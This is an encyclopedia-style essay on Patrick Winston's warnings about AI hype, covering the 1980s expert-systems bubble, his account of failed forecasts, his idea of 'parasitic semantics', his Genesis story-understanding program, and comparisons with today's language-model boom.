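# Patrick Winston's warnings about AI hype and inflated expectations

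## Winston's career and his account of the 1980s expert-systems boom

Patrick Henry Winston (1943–2019) was an American computer scientist who directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and spoke publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) from the early 1980s until his death. He warned about commercial booms that collapse, failed forecasts of thinking machines, programs that look smarter than they are, and the fear of superintelligence, a hypothetical machine intelligence far beyond human ability. He also promoted AI and had his own company that sold it.

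According to MIT News' *Professor Patrick Winston, former director of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, dies*, Winston came to MIT in 1961, earned three degrees there, wrote his thesis with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and joined the faculty in 1970. He ran the laboratory from 1972 to 1997, wrote a widely used textbook and served as president of the AAAI, the field's main professional society. He also co-founded Ascent Technology, which sells scheduling software to airports and airlines, so he had a commercial interest when he told executives how to make AI pay.

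Winston worked in symbolic AI, which builds programs out of explicit descriptions and rules. Its main commercial product was the expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, collected from human specialists, to a narrow problem. MYCIN, for example, was a Stanford program of the 1970s that helped doctors choose antibiotics. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) gives one of MYCIN's rules. If the patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained culture shows no organisms and the patient has serious burns, the program counts this as evidence for a particular bacterium. A doctor can read such a rule and dispute it. Neural networks consist of simple units joined by numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples, so they contain no comparable rules to read. Deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, has dominated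 AI since the early 2010s. According to MIT Technology Review's *Patrick Winston*, Winston joked late in life that he belonged to "the lunatic fringe that still works on symbolic reasoning".

An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after the field fails to meet expectations. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, dates the first from the mid-1970s to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. The second followed the expert-systems boom, and Winston drew most of his views on AI as a business from that episode.

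### During the boom

The boom grew partly out of a shortage of money in the universities. In the late 1970s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency and the main patron of American AI, began to cut its support. It had also moved from funding institutions to funding particular projects, as Winston told Phillips in an interview, and that made money harder for AI researchers to get. They looked to industry. (Phillips wrote her thesis under Winston's supervision, so her history is not a wholly independent check on his memory, though she interviewed some twenty other people and combed the trade press.)

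In 1983 MIT's Industrial Liaison Program held a colloquium on the commercial uses of AI. It brought together academics, financiers, industrial researchers and companies already using AI programs. Winston and Karen Prendergast edited the transcripts as *The AI Business* (1984). Clocksin's review *Giving 'em the Business*, which first appeared in *Nature*, described the colloquium as an attempt to clear the air when marketing men were hiding the technology's real potential under hyperbole.

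In the book, Winston admitted to a certain scorn for the term "expert system". Clocksin thought this would puzzle a casual reader, because the first six chapters after the editors' introduction described some of the best work in the field. That work included XCON, which configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and saved its users substantial sums. But Winston also promoted AI in the book. In the closing chapter, he and Prendergast wrote that a country or company strong in AI would be strong in whatever AI could help with, and that this "may be just about everything".

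Clocksin was hard on the editors' own contributions. Their opening chapter placed MIT at the centre of AI and divided the field's short history into ages, including a Dawn Age and a Renaissance. He called this "cavalier treatment" that practising researchers would not take seriously and that might dangerously mislead everyone else. He praised the summing-up at the end and much of what the sixteen other contributors wrote, but objected to the editors' offhand, shoot-from-the-hip manner, which general readers could mistake for experience. The criticism seems fair, because an author who disdains a label but promises nearly everything a few chapters later does little to lower expectations.

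Winston included contributors in the volume who were more skeptical than he was. Minsky complained that the commercial successes of the day rested on ten-year-old research and that hardly anyone was doing the basic work on which later successes would depend. The venture capitalist Frederick Adler called AI "faddish" and asked what need it met. William Janeway, an economist and investment banker, suggested that the parts worth financing might be the ones that had stopped being AI.

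The best-known warnings of 1984 also came from people other than Winston. At that year's AAAI conference, Drew McDermott of Yale opened a panel transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He described a worst case in which the Pentagon's big AI programme collapsed, Japan's made no progress, every startup failed and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. He noted that some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think it likely, but he wanted the field to discipline itself and educate the public.

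Roger Schank, also of Yale, said large corporations were staffing AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. He predicted that those groups would produce less than the company expected, the company's president would complain to someone near the Secretary of Defense, and the government would lose interest in AI. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University disagreed. He expected disappointed customers to become better informed and keep paying, but the AI winter that followed contradicted his prediction.

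Winston did not speak on the panel. According to the encyclopedia article *AI winter*, Schank and Minsky warned businesses at that meeting, but Minsky is not among the speakers in the published transcript either. Minsky's documented protest from that year is his chapter in Winston's book.

### The bubble as he told it in 2011

Winston gave his own account in an April 2011 talk on the history of AI. The transcript is part of InfiniteMIT's *Computation and the Transformation of Practically Everything*. In a short passage on the boom, he described the early 1980s as a time of "enthusiasm for entrepreneurship", a mild phrase for what others might call hysteria.

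Winston began his account with fear of Japan. He said that for about five years the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum taught that the Japanese would soon overwhelm America because they had embraced rule-based expert systems. Japan had launched its Fifth Generation Project in 1981, a joint effort of government, industry and universities to make AI a reality by 1992. Feigenbaum's book on the project, written with Pamela McCorduck, came out in 1983 and, according to Phillips, was meant to scare readers into action. It brought money to AI research, although the fear proved unfounded. Winston did not mention that Feigenbaum had also co-founded Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, two of the leading expert-system companies.

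Winston recalled vast conferences at which people tried to sell expert-systems technology to each other. This caricatures the market as a whole, because large corporations and government agencies bought a good deal of the technology. But Phillips's history of Carnegie Group, which four Carnegie Mellon scientists founded in 1983, shows what Winston had in mind. DEC paid $2 million for a tenth of the firm. Ford, Boeing and Texas Instruments bought stakes too, and by 1991 outside investors held 55% of the shares. These investors were also the firm's main customers, and two of them, DEC and Texas Instruments, wanted to resell its technology. As of 1989, Carnegie Group had never made a profit.

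Winston concluded from this that a new business had better solve somebody's problem or give somebody a new toy. "You can't build a business around a technology," he said. He remarked that one could call the era a kind of bubble, then moved on to the research of the later 1980s without describing the collapse.

According to Phillips, many of the leading companies sold expert-system "shells", which could apply rules but came with none. The customer had to supply the knowledge, which meant finding specialists, getting them to put what they knew into words and encoding the result. The shells usually ran in Lisp, a programming language that AI researchers loved but corporate computing departments did not know. To be of much use, the system also needed data from the company's other software, none of it written in Lisp, so somebody had to write code for each connection. Salesmen spent their time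 on the relative merits of forward and backward chaining, two ways of working through a set of rules. Customers never put most of the systems into use.

Forecasters had taken none of this into account. In 1986, their predictions for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion. Phillips puts actual revenue at around $400 million, a fifth of the lowest forecast. She warns that these figures are rough, because reputable magazines printed very different numbers for the same year.

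This record supports Winston's rule, with two reservations. First, some expert systems, such as XCON, did solve a customer's problem, and Winston himself said in 1997 that the best had paid for themselves within hours. Second, the rule leaves out hardware. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. built specialised computers that ran Lisp fast, and for some years they had buyers who needed the speed. Then cheap general-purpose machines caught up. A firm that understands its customers can still lose to such competition. Senator points out that Winston's own textbooks reflect the retreat from Lisp. Winston co-wrote *LISP* in 1981, then wrote introductions to C, C++, Java and Smalltalk in the 1990s.

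Winston believed that the boom had harmed research as well as investors. Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?* quotes him as saying at another MIT symposium, in May 2011, "What went wrong went wrong in the '80s." According to The Kurzweil Library's *Unthinking Machines* (2011), he blamed the field's stagnation on early attempts to commercialise it, the loss of funding after the Cold War, and scientific reasons of the field's own making.

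### Raisins and airport gates

In September 1997, a few months after Winston stepped down as director, MIT held a two-day briefing for about 300 senior managers and corporate strategists. Winston summed up the proceedings in *Rethinking Artificial Intelligence*, and the first of his "big messages" was that AI was back.

Winston built his argument on a prediction by Esther Dyson, who edited the trade publication *Release 1.0*. She said AI would not matter commercially until companies embedded it in their mainstream systems like raisins in raisin bread. Winston thought events had proved her right. The expert system of the 1980s ran alone on its own machine and was supposed to do an expensive specialist's job for less money. The successful AI of the 1990s ran on standard operating systems, was written in popular languages, drew on large databases, could handle messy data and left part of the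 work to a person. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University had already expressed the idea at the 1984 panel with his formula of 10% AI and 90% everything else.

Winston's second lesson was that AI should be used to create revenue before it is used to replace people. MIT News' *Speakers discuss past, present and future of AI* reported that he told the audience the field had finally learned that "nobody cares about saving money" by replacing expensive specialists with advanced technology. He had found that buyers of new technology get more excited about new revenue than about savings, though he gave no figures for this. Senator's explanation for the poor return on replacing specialists is that an expert system often took over only a small part of a professional's work. Diagnosis, for instance, takes up little of a doctor's day, so automating it saves the doctor little time.

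His working example was assigning airport gates. Suppose a wide-body jet due to leave its gate at 3:00 will now leave at 3:40, and another aircraft is due at the same gate at 3:10. Only some gates can take the second aircraft. One of those is free but has a flight arriving in half an hour, and another is so far away that connecting passengers would miss their planes. A controller has to find a change that respects all the limits and disrupts few other flights, then do it again when the next delay comes in. Airlines used to do this by hand, with magnets on a board.

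Rules suit the problem well, since experienced controllers can state most of the limits. But a rule-based program is useless without data on where the aircraft are. According to Phillips, the gate system that Ascent developed with Continental Airlines in 1987 therefore had a small expert-system component and a huge systems-integration component. She reports that Ascent's software saved $50,000 to $100,000 a day at Delta's hub in Atlanta, or roughly $18 million to $37 million a year. Her account of the company is based on an interview with Winston.

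These savings seem to conflict with the claim that buyers prefer revenue. Ascent's best commercial reference was a system that cut costs, and Winston, in his summary of the briefing, recommended AI for saving "mountains of money" in resource allocation, which was his company's business. The two statements are compatible if the claim is mainly about replacing experts, since Delta saved money by making better use of gates, aircraft and crews without replacing the controller. Still, the claim is weaker than it sounded in the talk because it needs so much explanation.

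Ascent's early history does not fit the main rule neatly either. Winston, Prendergast and two colleagues founded it in 1986 without knowing what problem they would solve or what product they would make, and a friend from Harvard Business School suggested airlines. Phillips places the founding after the AI bubble, but attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*, so Winston started an AI company near the top of the boom he later mocked.

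Ascent differed from other firms in taking no venture capital, which let it grow slowly while it looked for customers, and in building its AI into a system an airline already needed. It was also lucky. Continental had worried that a small startup might disappear, and the contract let either party keep the system if the other went bankrupt. Continental itself then went bankrupt, which let Ascent keep the system. After some lean years, Ascent gained an urgent military customer during the 1991 Gulf War and wrote a logistics system for it in ten weeks. DARPA eventually provided about a third of Ascent's revenue, the same kind of dependence on government that Phillips criticizes in the firms that stumbled. By 1999 Ascent was a sound business but still a small one, with around 30 employees, which is perhaps what one should expect from the raisin theory.

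Winston was nonetheless optimistic about the market. In the abstract of *The Thinking Machine*, a talk from his years as director, he promised that ideas then in the laboratory would enable "a host of new products", from rationally designed drugs to information systems for the web. He objected to selling AI as such, but not to selling products that contained it.

### The rule and the present boom

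The current boom is based on large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text. Senator compared this boom with the expert-systems boom in a paper for the AAAI's 2026 conference. Two of his lessons from the 1980s, to start from the customer's problem and to treat an AI technique as one component of a larger application, are similar to Winston's. His third is that researchers should be careful about what they claim.

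Senator puts investment in expert systems at about $1 billion in 1985, whereas corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024, and 78% of organisations used AI for at least one function. Senator also cites a finding by MIT's NANDA project that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Winston would have found this familiar, since firms often run pilots when they have bought a technology and are still looking for a problem to solve with it. But the figure is weak evidence about the technology itself, because pilots can fail for the same reasons as any software project, and it leaves out everyone who uses a chatbot without a pilot.

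Taken literally, the rule that nobody can build a business around a technology has proved false. OpenAI and Anthropic take in billions of dollars a year from general-purpose models and leave customers to find many of the uses for themselves. Teknowledge and IntelliCorp tried to run much the same kind of business, but an expert-system shell came empty, and filling it with knowledge was the main expense. A language model already contains extensive, if unreliable, knowledge from the internet, and customers can question it in plain English, which largely removes the step that ruined the shell companies. Winston's fuller wording, about solving a problem or providing a toy, fits this better than the slogan, because people found chatbots useful and amusing before anyone had built them into a larger product.

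Revenue does not settle whether investors have paid too much. Senator distinguishes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, expectations fail and investors withdraw their money, as happened with expert systems. In realism, the bubble deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet did, though only after a painful correction following the hype of the late 1990s. Senator hopes for realism but does not rule out explosion. His evidence ends in 2025, and models have become far more capable since, so a simple repeat of the 1980s seems less likely on technical grounds.

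The financial comparison is less clear. Manufacturers built Lisp machines in small numbers and sold them mostly to research laboratories, whereas today's specialised AI hardware comes from some of the world's best-capitalised corporations, the most valuable of which, according to Senator, is Nvidia. A seller of that size can survive a slump that would have put Symbolics out of business. But many of Nvidia's chips go to other companies that are themselves selling AI, which does resemble the conferences Winston remembered. To judge how close the resemblance is, we would need to know how much of the industry's income comes from people with a problem to solve and how much comes from other AI companies and their investors, as much of Carnegie Group's did.

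## Why he thought forecasts of machine intelligence kept failing

A small group of researchers met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956 to plan the new field of artificial intelligence, and they thought their goals might take a decade or two. In his April 2011 talk, Winston suggested that they should perhaps have allowed a century or two. The commercial bubble can explain only part of why forecasts failed, because the failures began well before anyone had much AI to sell. Winston put more of the blame on how researchers interpreted their own successes and chose what to work on.

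### Calculus and toy blocks

His first example was a program that James Slagle wrote at MIT for his doctorate in 1961. It did symbolic integration, a part of first-year calculus that takes some ingenuity. The program rewrote a difficult integral as one or more easier ones and repeated this until it reached integrals it could look up in a table. In the transcript published by InfiniteMIT, Winston says it did as well on freshman calculus quizzes as the very best MIT undergraduates of the day. He was not surprised that such programs led people to expect general intelligence within a few years, or maybe a couple of decades.

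Winston said researchers had forgotten that common sense is much harder to program than expert performance in a narrow technical field. A person who can integrate difficult functions can almost certainly also hold a conversation and pour a glass of water, but Slagle's integration program could do neither. One likely reason is that experts have already written down much of what a programmer needs, such as the rules of calculus, while nobody has written down everything a child knows about water and glasses.

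The gap remained fifty years later. According to MIT News' *Of minds and machines*, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum told an MIT symposium in May 2011 that with enough resources one could build an expert-level system for a well-defined task, but that no single robot could learn languages, play chess and negotiate a job offer.

Winston's second example included his own early work. Around 1970, MIT researchers wrote programs that dealt with toy blocks. Terry Winograd's program held a dialogue, David Waltz's interpreted line drawings, Gerald Sussman's learned to manipulate the blocks, and Winston's learned concepts, such as that of an arch, from very few examples. He called all four "model-backed", meaning that each relied on an explicit model of its world. Blocks have flat faces and stand in a few simple relations to one another, so a programmer can list nearly everything that matters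 about them. Winston conceded that harder worlds had perhaps not been so easy to model.

He also mentioned that the laboratory's computers were then about 10,000 times slower than the laptop running his slides and had a ten-thousandth of the memory. He thought it a miracle that anyone had got anything done. He offered this as a tribute to the researchers. He did not list slow computers among the reasons the forecasts failed, which now looks like the largest omission in his account.

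### Gadgets and Marr's three levels

"We computer scientists love our gadgets," Winston said in the same talk. His example was boosting, a technique that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one. When somebody invents something that clever, others get excited and look for problems to solve with it. Winston thought they ought to start from a problem and ask what it takes to solve it. Researchers were making the same mistake he had seen in the expert-systems market.

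Winston took his remedy from David Marr, a vision researcher at MIT who died in 1980. Marr held that a full explanation of any system that processes information has three levels. *Marr's Three Levels* (McClamrock, 1991) lists them as computational, algorithmic and implementational. Marr used a cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is addition, and why addition is the right way to combine prices. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementational level covers the physical parts, such as gears or transistors, which don't explain why the shop needs addition.

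Winston's summary differed slightly. He began with the computational problem, then took up the constraints and the general shape of a solution, and left algorithms and hardware for last. This order turned a scheme for explaining things into a set of steps for doing research. Technique came last, which is why he thought the scheme would keep people from focusing on gadgets. He said it was just the scientific method, and he regretted that cognitive scientists remembered Marr better than computer scientists did.

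The advice is sound when someone can state the problem exactly, as with addition. Common sense has no exact definition, and a researcher who waits for one may wait a long time. Training a neural network avoids this difficulty because the designer supplies examples of right answers instead of a definition.

Winston had little faith in neural nets in 2011. He said they seemed to come around "every 30 years or so", citing the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the 1940s and the revival of the 1980s. The interval is rough and skips the wave of interest around 1960, but his view of neural nets as a recurring fashion fits how he approached them as a teacher. In a lecture from about 2015, he recalled that he and his colleagues had almost dropped the subject from MIT's introductory AI course in 2010, because nobody had made a neural net that was "worth a darn for doing anything". That was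 too harsh, as neural networks had been reading handwritten bank cheques since the 1990s. The staff kept the topic mainly so that students would not waste time reinventing it.

### Mechanistic balkanization

On 3 May 2011, two weeks after the April talk, Winston sat on a panel of pioneers at the symposium where Tenenbaum also spoke. Stephen Cass reported on it the next day in *Technology Review*, in "Unthinking Machines" (cited in Language Log's *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky*). The Kurzweil Library's summary of the article reduces Winston's main complaint to a few words about specialities such as neural networks and genetic algorithms. InfiniteMIT's transcript, *Brains, Minds and Machines*, contains his own words.

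Winston blamed commerce, a distraction from which he said the field had never recovered. He also blamed the end of the Cold War, after which sponsors who had liked to be "princes of science" began to want demonstrations and short-term results. But he called "the mechanistic Balkanization of the field" the "most insidious problem", meaning that AI had split into communities formed around mechanisms rather than problems. Neural nets, genetic algorithms and probabilistic inference each acquired their own conferences, and people who attended them tended to work on whatever their mechanism could handle.

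University departments at the time also hired people according to the mechanism they worked on. Winston said that in about 1995, when he was on his department's search committee, he had a nightmare in which Jesus applied for a professorship. In the dream, the committee sent the standard rejection letter and added that it was not looking for a theologian that year.

His remedy was a five-step version of Marr's method. He wanted researchers to describe the behaviour they want to understand, formulate it as a computational problem, propose a solution, build a system to find out what they have left out, and then extract the principles that made the system work. He added the last step after a student pointed out that the Romans could improve their catapults but could not understand them without Newton's mechanics.

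The three causes are not equally convincing. Funding had begun to move towards particular projects in the late 1970s, as Winston had told Phillips, so the end of the Cold War can only have strengthened an existing trend. Winston also ran one of the leading AI laboratories for most of the period he was describing, and he said nothing about what he might have done differently. As for balkanization, most sciences split into specialities as they grow, and a difficult technique may need people who will stay with it through bad years. Specialist conferences gave neural-net researchers somewhere to publish when much of the field, including Winston, thought their method nearly useless.

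### A golden age and a grey age

In April 2011 Winston called the previous twenty years "a golden age" for AI applications. He showed a robot vacuum cleaner, his own company's software for allocating airport gates, and a system that lines up different images of a patient's brain so that surgeons can operate with less damage. A colleague had told him that AI had won, because nobody could build a big system any more without some AI in it. But Winston thought everyone in the field felt that progress towards understanding human intelligence had been slower than expected, and he suggested that "maybe it's a grey age", though not quite a dark one.

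This rests on his distinction between the engineering of AI, which builds useful systems, and the science of AI, which explains how intelligence works. He had drawn it years earlier, before deep learning overtook his work, so he did not invent it as an excuse. In his short essay *Why I am Optimistic*, he called AI a grand success from the engineering perspective but wrote that from the scientific perspective "not so much has been accomplished".

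### Winston's own forecast

In the same essay, Winston forecast that researchers could discover the computational basis of natural intelligence "during the next ten years or so". The essay is undated, but it cites a book from 1996, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Course Bibliography* lists it as the first reading for a course he taught in spring 2002. Winston also says that AI was born in the 1960s and concedes that 30 years is not long for a science, which suggests he wrote it in the late 1990s. Even if he wrote it as late as 2002, the ten years had passed by 2012.

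His optimism rested on the theory that intelligence lies in vision, language and movement themselves. Most researchers, he wrote, treated these as input and output channels for a separate reasoning engine. Brain scans showed that the visual areas become active when a person with closed eyes thinks of a letter. When someone hears the noun "hammer" and thinks of the verb "pound", a part of the cerebellum that textbooks assigned to fine motor control becomes active. Anatomists had also found that for every bundle of nerve fibres running one way, another runs back. Winston thought there were too many returning fibres for fine-tuning alone, and concluded that the brain reuses its perceptual equipment for thinking.

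Winston said progress on this theory would be either rapid or nonexistent. If five to ten years brought no substantial progress towards understanding intelligence, he would reluctantly have to conclude that his ideas were "unequal to the task". He expected critics to reply that they had heard such promises before, about rule-based systems and neural nets. He answered that until someone produced results, the contest was between "a new dream and a variety of already played out dreams".

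The forecast failed by that test. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, Winston was still assigning the essay in spring 2006, for a class session in which he reflected on AI's first fifty years. In 2011 he spoke of the grey age. In *The Right Way*, Winston (2012) wrote that "we still do not have a computational theory of human intelligence". He reviewed the approaches of Turing, Minsky and others, including neural nets and statistics, and found that none had yet shown signs that success was near. He did not list his own theory of the channels. He had kept a version of it, the idea that people answer many common-sense questions by imagining a scene and inspecting it, and combined it with a newer hypothesis about stories.

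Winston (2012) also set a later date in *The next 50 years*, predicting that a genuine computational theory of human intelligence would emerge within fifty years if researchers stuck to "the right, biologically inspired questions". The longer horizon was sensible, but the condition makes the forecast much harder to refute than his earlier one. If there is no theory in 2062, a defender can always say that the field asked the wrong questions. Winston acknowledged his own optimism, telling the May 2011 panel that his research required only one quality, "naive optimism in the face of overwhelming contraindication".

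### The diagnosis after 2012

A few months after *The Right Way* appeared, neural nets came back when Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto trained one with 60 million adjustable numbers to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Winston said in his 2015 lecture that it had "stunned the world" and that the runner-up was not even close. He had republished his dismissal of neural nets in 2012, and New Savanna's *Patrick Henry Winston, "The Next 50 years"* (2024) judges that dismissal reasonable until that year.

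Most of the progress since then has come from larger networks, more data and more computing power. Researchers found a powerful method and then looked for problems to solve with it. AI100's *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* (2021) compares the choice between two approaches to nature versus nurture: experts can design a solution for each problem, or a general method can learn it from data. The best-known case for the general method is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Sutton argues that methods able to use growing computing power have repeatedly beaten those that build in human knowledge. On this view, the blocks-world programs failed to carry over because they depended on hand-built models, and the forecasts failed largely because the machines were too slow, a limit Winston noted on his slides.

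Deep learning also ended much of the balkanization, but it did so by one camp absorbing the others, which was not what Winston wanted. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) attributes the change to benchmarking, in which researchers compete for the best score on a shared test. The paper describes a monoculture of scaling that discourages exploration, and says its success challenges the belief that science needs basic, exploratory research. That belief was the premise of the 2011 symposium. Still, benchmarking does put the problem first, if crudely, because any mechanism can compete. Hinton's network prevailed because it recognised pictures better, regardless of which techniques were in fashion.

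Mathematics gives the hardest test, and it is where Winston's story began. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

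One could answer that Slagle's program showed that brilliance at mathematics does not imply general intelligence. That is still logically true, but it is a much less persuasive answer now, because Slagle's program could only integrate, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers questions in plain English.

Winston's better reply would be that performance does not explain human intelligence. Noam Chomsky made a similar point on the 2011 panel. He said someone could film swarming bees, analyse the footage statistically and predict quite well what the bees will do next, without doing the work of a scientist who studies bee communication. The Riemann proof likewise does not explain how Riemann came to his conjecture. Language Log partly answers this objection by arguing that statistical methods are themselves new scientific instruments, comparable to the microscope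 and the telescope. Even with these instruments, nobody has produced the computational theory of human intelligence that Winston was waiting for.

This reply defends his account of the science of AI, but it does much less to defend his account of the forecasts. The people who expected general intelligence soon after 1961 were predicting what machines would do, and machines came to do much of it without the theory or the reform of research that he prescribed. Marr's levels help to show how odd this result is. Engineers can state the task they set a language model in its first stage of training, predicting the next piece of text, and they know the hardware in detail, but so far they can describe only fragments of the algorithm the trained network follows when it works out a proof.

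## Why he said AI systems look smarter than they are

Winston thought people gave a program too much credit when they could see its answers but not how it reached them. In a 2010 class at MIT, he said that the statistical learning programs his students had just studied could do really smart things but "don't have any idea about what they're doing". Five years later he gave a name to the mistake of overrating such programs, and a better example of it.

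### What a caption seems to know

In November 2014 researchers at Google presented a program that wrote captions for photographs. One neural network turned the picture into numbers, and another turned the numbers into a sentence. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) explain in *Show and Tell* that they trained the program on images paired with descriptions, adjusting it to make each description as probable as possible given its image. Gizmodo's *Google’s Image Recognition Software Can Now Describe Entire Scenes* quoted one of the program's captions, "a group of young people playing a game of frisbee".

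Winston discussed the program in a 2015 lecture on story understanding. He was almost certainly showing the frisbee picture, judging by his remarks about motion, play and youth. He said the program didn't know about motion, because it had learned from still photographs, and didn't know about play or what it means to be young either. If someone replaced the faces with those of old people, he said, it would probably print the same words. He called the effect "parasitic semantics", meaning that the intelligence comes from the reader's interpretation of the sentence and not from the program.

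The public stir puzzled him, and this was also the only explanation he could find for it. If a person writes that young people are playing frisbee, we can safely assume the writer knows that the disc flies, that the players are chasing it and that they are probably having fun. Readers assumed the program knew these things too. WORLD's *Words and actions* said computers might now be able to describe reality as well as humans, or better.

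The program's scores did not support that. On one set of pictures, it scored 59 on BLEU-1, which measures how many of a caption's words also appear in human descriptions. The previous best was 25, and people scored about 69. BLEU-1 also cannot show whether a program knows what the words mean.

WORLD printed a person's caption for the same photograph, which mentioned "men" playing frisbee in the park; "young" was the program's word. Perhaps the word had often appeared in descriptions of similar scenes, which would fit Winston's suspicion, but he gave no sign of having tried the test with old faces. His argument from still photographs also leaves out the human-written sentences in the training data, which carry some information about motion and play, if only through which words go together. Language models have since learned a great deal from text alone.

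### School buses, Watson and a thirsty cat

In the same lecture Winston showed two pictures of a school bus that look identical to a person. A standard deep network labelled only one of them a school bus. He said only a few pixels differed, though the usual method for making such pictures changes many pixels by amounts too small to see. He also showed images that look nothing like a bus but were labelled as one by a network, presumably because of some shared texture.

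A reader who sees the label "school bus" imagines a vehicle with wheels, windows and children inside. The altered picture shows that the network relied at least partly on something else. The network had still learned something, since such networks sorted ordinary photographs very well.

In the April 2011 talk published by InfiniteMIT, Winston called Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year, a tremendous engineering achievement and a testament to what 30 smart people can do in several years. But he also relayed an objection, which he credited to philosophers, that Watson couldn't attend a conference about itself because it had no model of itself and couldn't describe how it worked.

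In *The Story Understanding Story*, Winston (2014) said Watson was intelligent in some ways, and maybe superior to people in some. He borrowed Minsky's term "suitcase word" for words such as "intelligence" and "creativity", which cover so many things that people can stuff anything into them. He preferred narrower questions, such as whether a system has a model of itself or of somebody else. He also made fun of critics who demanded too much of machines. If a machine must compose like Mozart to count as intelligent, he argued, then nobody except Mozart has ever been intelligent, and even Mozart couldn't write Shakespeare's plays.

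Parasitic semantics is a milder charge than it sounds, because Winston accepted that a machine had some intelligence and objected only to readers who credited it with the wrong kinds. In *Model-based Story Summary*, Winston (2015) similarly called the caption program "no doubt an engineering marvel" but wrote that it shed little or no light on human vision.

Winston's last example used three pictures: one of him drinking, one of him raising a glass in a toast, and one of a cat drinking. The two pictures of him look far more alike than either looks like the picture of the cat, but people group the cat with Winston drinking. He thought they did so because the two pictures share a story, in which thirst leads to some action that gets liquid into the mouth. He said in 2015 that no deep network trained on pictures of him would ever recognise that the cat was drinking.

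Winston had reason to think recognising actions was hard. He had taken part in a DARPA programme that set out to recognise 48 activities. After a couple of years the agency cut the list to 17, and by the end it said anyone who could recognise six reliably would be a hero.

### The strong story hypothesis

Winston had an alternative to statistical methods, though he knew few people shared his taste. In December 2018, the month of his "lunatic fringe" joke to MIT Technology Review, he and his student Dylan Holmes released a long report on this alternative, which rested on what he called the strong story hypothesis. His 2011 paper *The Strong Story Hypothesis and the Directed Perception Hypothesis* defined it as the claim that the mechanisms that let humans tell, understand and recombine stories separate human intelligence from that of other primates.

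Winston took part of the argument from the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall. For perhaps 100,000 years, people with roughly modern bodies made simple stone tools and used fire but left no art. Then, some 50,000 to 70,000 years ago, they began to make jewellery, and later figurines and cave paintings. Tattersall thinks they had begun to think in symbols. Chomsky suggested that they had become able to combine two concepts into a third, without limit. Winston added that this ability would let people describe events, link the descriptions into stories, and use remembered stories to explain and predict.

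His favourite supporting experiment came from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. An experimenter hides something in one corner of a rectangular room and then spins the subject around. Rats, small children and adults all search the correct corner and the one diagonally opposite, which has the same shape. If one wall is blue, adults use it to choose between the two corners, but rats and small children do not. Adults also fail to use it while repeating aloud a text that someone is reading to them, even though they report having seen the blue wall. The experiment is good evidence that language helps people combine shape with colour, but much weaker evidence that stories are the foundation of human thought. Winston admitted that Spelke interpreted the result differently.

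Winston and his students built a program called Genesis to test the hypothesis. Its best-known text is a summary of *Macbeth* that the group wrote for it in short, plain sentences. A parser called START breaks each sentence into parts, and Genesis rebuilds them as descriptions of who did what to whom. It then applies if-then rules, which the group also supplied in English. One rule is that if X kills Y, Y becomes dead, so Genesis adds Duncan's death, which the summary never states. Another is that if X angers Y, Y may kill X. Genesis uses a "may" rule only to connect two events already in the story, and only when it has no other explanation for the second.

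The result is a graph of events and causes, which Genesis searches for larger patterns. One such pattern is revenge, defined as X harming Y and this leading, through any number of steps, to Y harming X. In the play, Macbeth murders Lady Macduff. The rules add that this harms her husband and that the harm angers him. Macduff later kills Macbeth, and a "may" rule links his anger to the killing. Genesis then finds revenge, although the word does not appear in the summary.

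The same pattern applies to an account of the 2007 cyberattack on Estonia, with countries in place of people. The graph is also useful for summaries. Genesis cut one *Macbeth* summary from 85 elements to 14 by keeping only those related to Pyrrhic victory, a success that ends in ruin.

### Genesis under the same test

A reader who hears that a program found revenge in *Macbeth* may imagine that it knows something about grief, honour and hatred. The program, Genesis, used a rule about harm and a search procedure. Winston's own lecture encouraged that impression of deeper understanding. Genesis can record its steps in English while it answers a question and then treat that record as another story, and he told the audience that one could call the system "aware of its own behavior". He added that awareness was a big suitcase word, but he had been less forgiving about the word "young".

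In *The Genesis Enterprise* (2018), Winston and Holmes conceded that one could reasonably wonder whether Genesis understood killing, since it had no senses and nothing tied its symbols to the physical world. A colleague, Zhutian Yang, had looked for more rules about killing in ConceptNet, a large public collection of common-sense statements, and found about 50 that seemed usable. Adding them made no important difference to the test stories. Winston and Holmes remarked that Genesis would "start blurting out a lot of rules" about killing and seem to understand it better, though nothing new would be modelled, which is an example of parasitic semantics.

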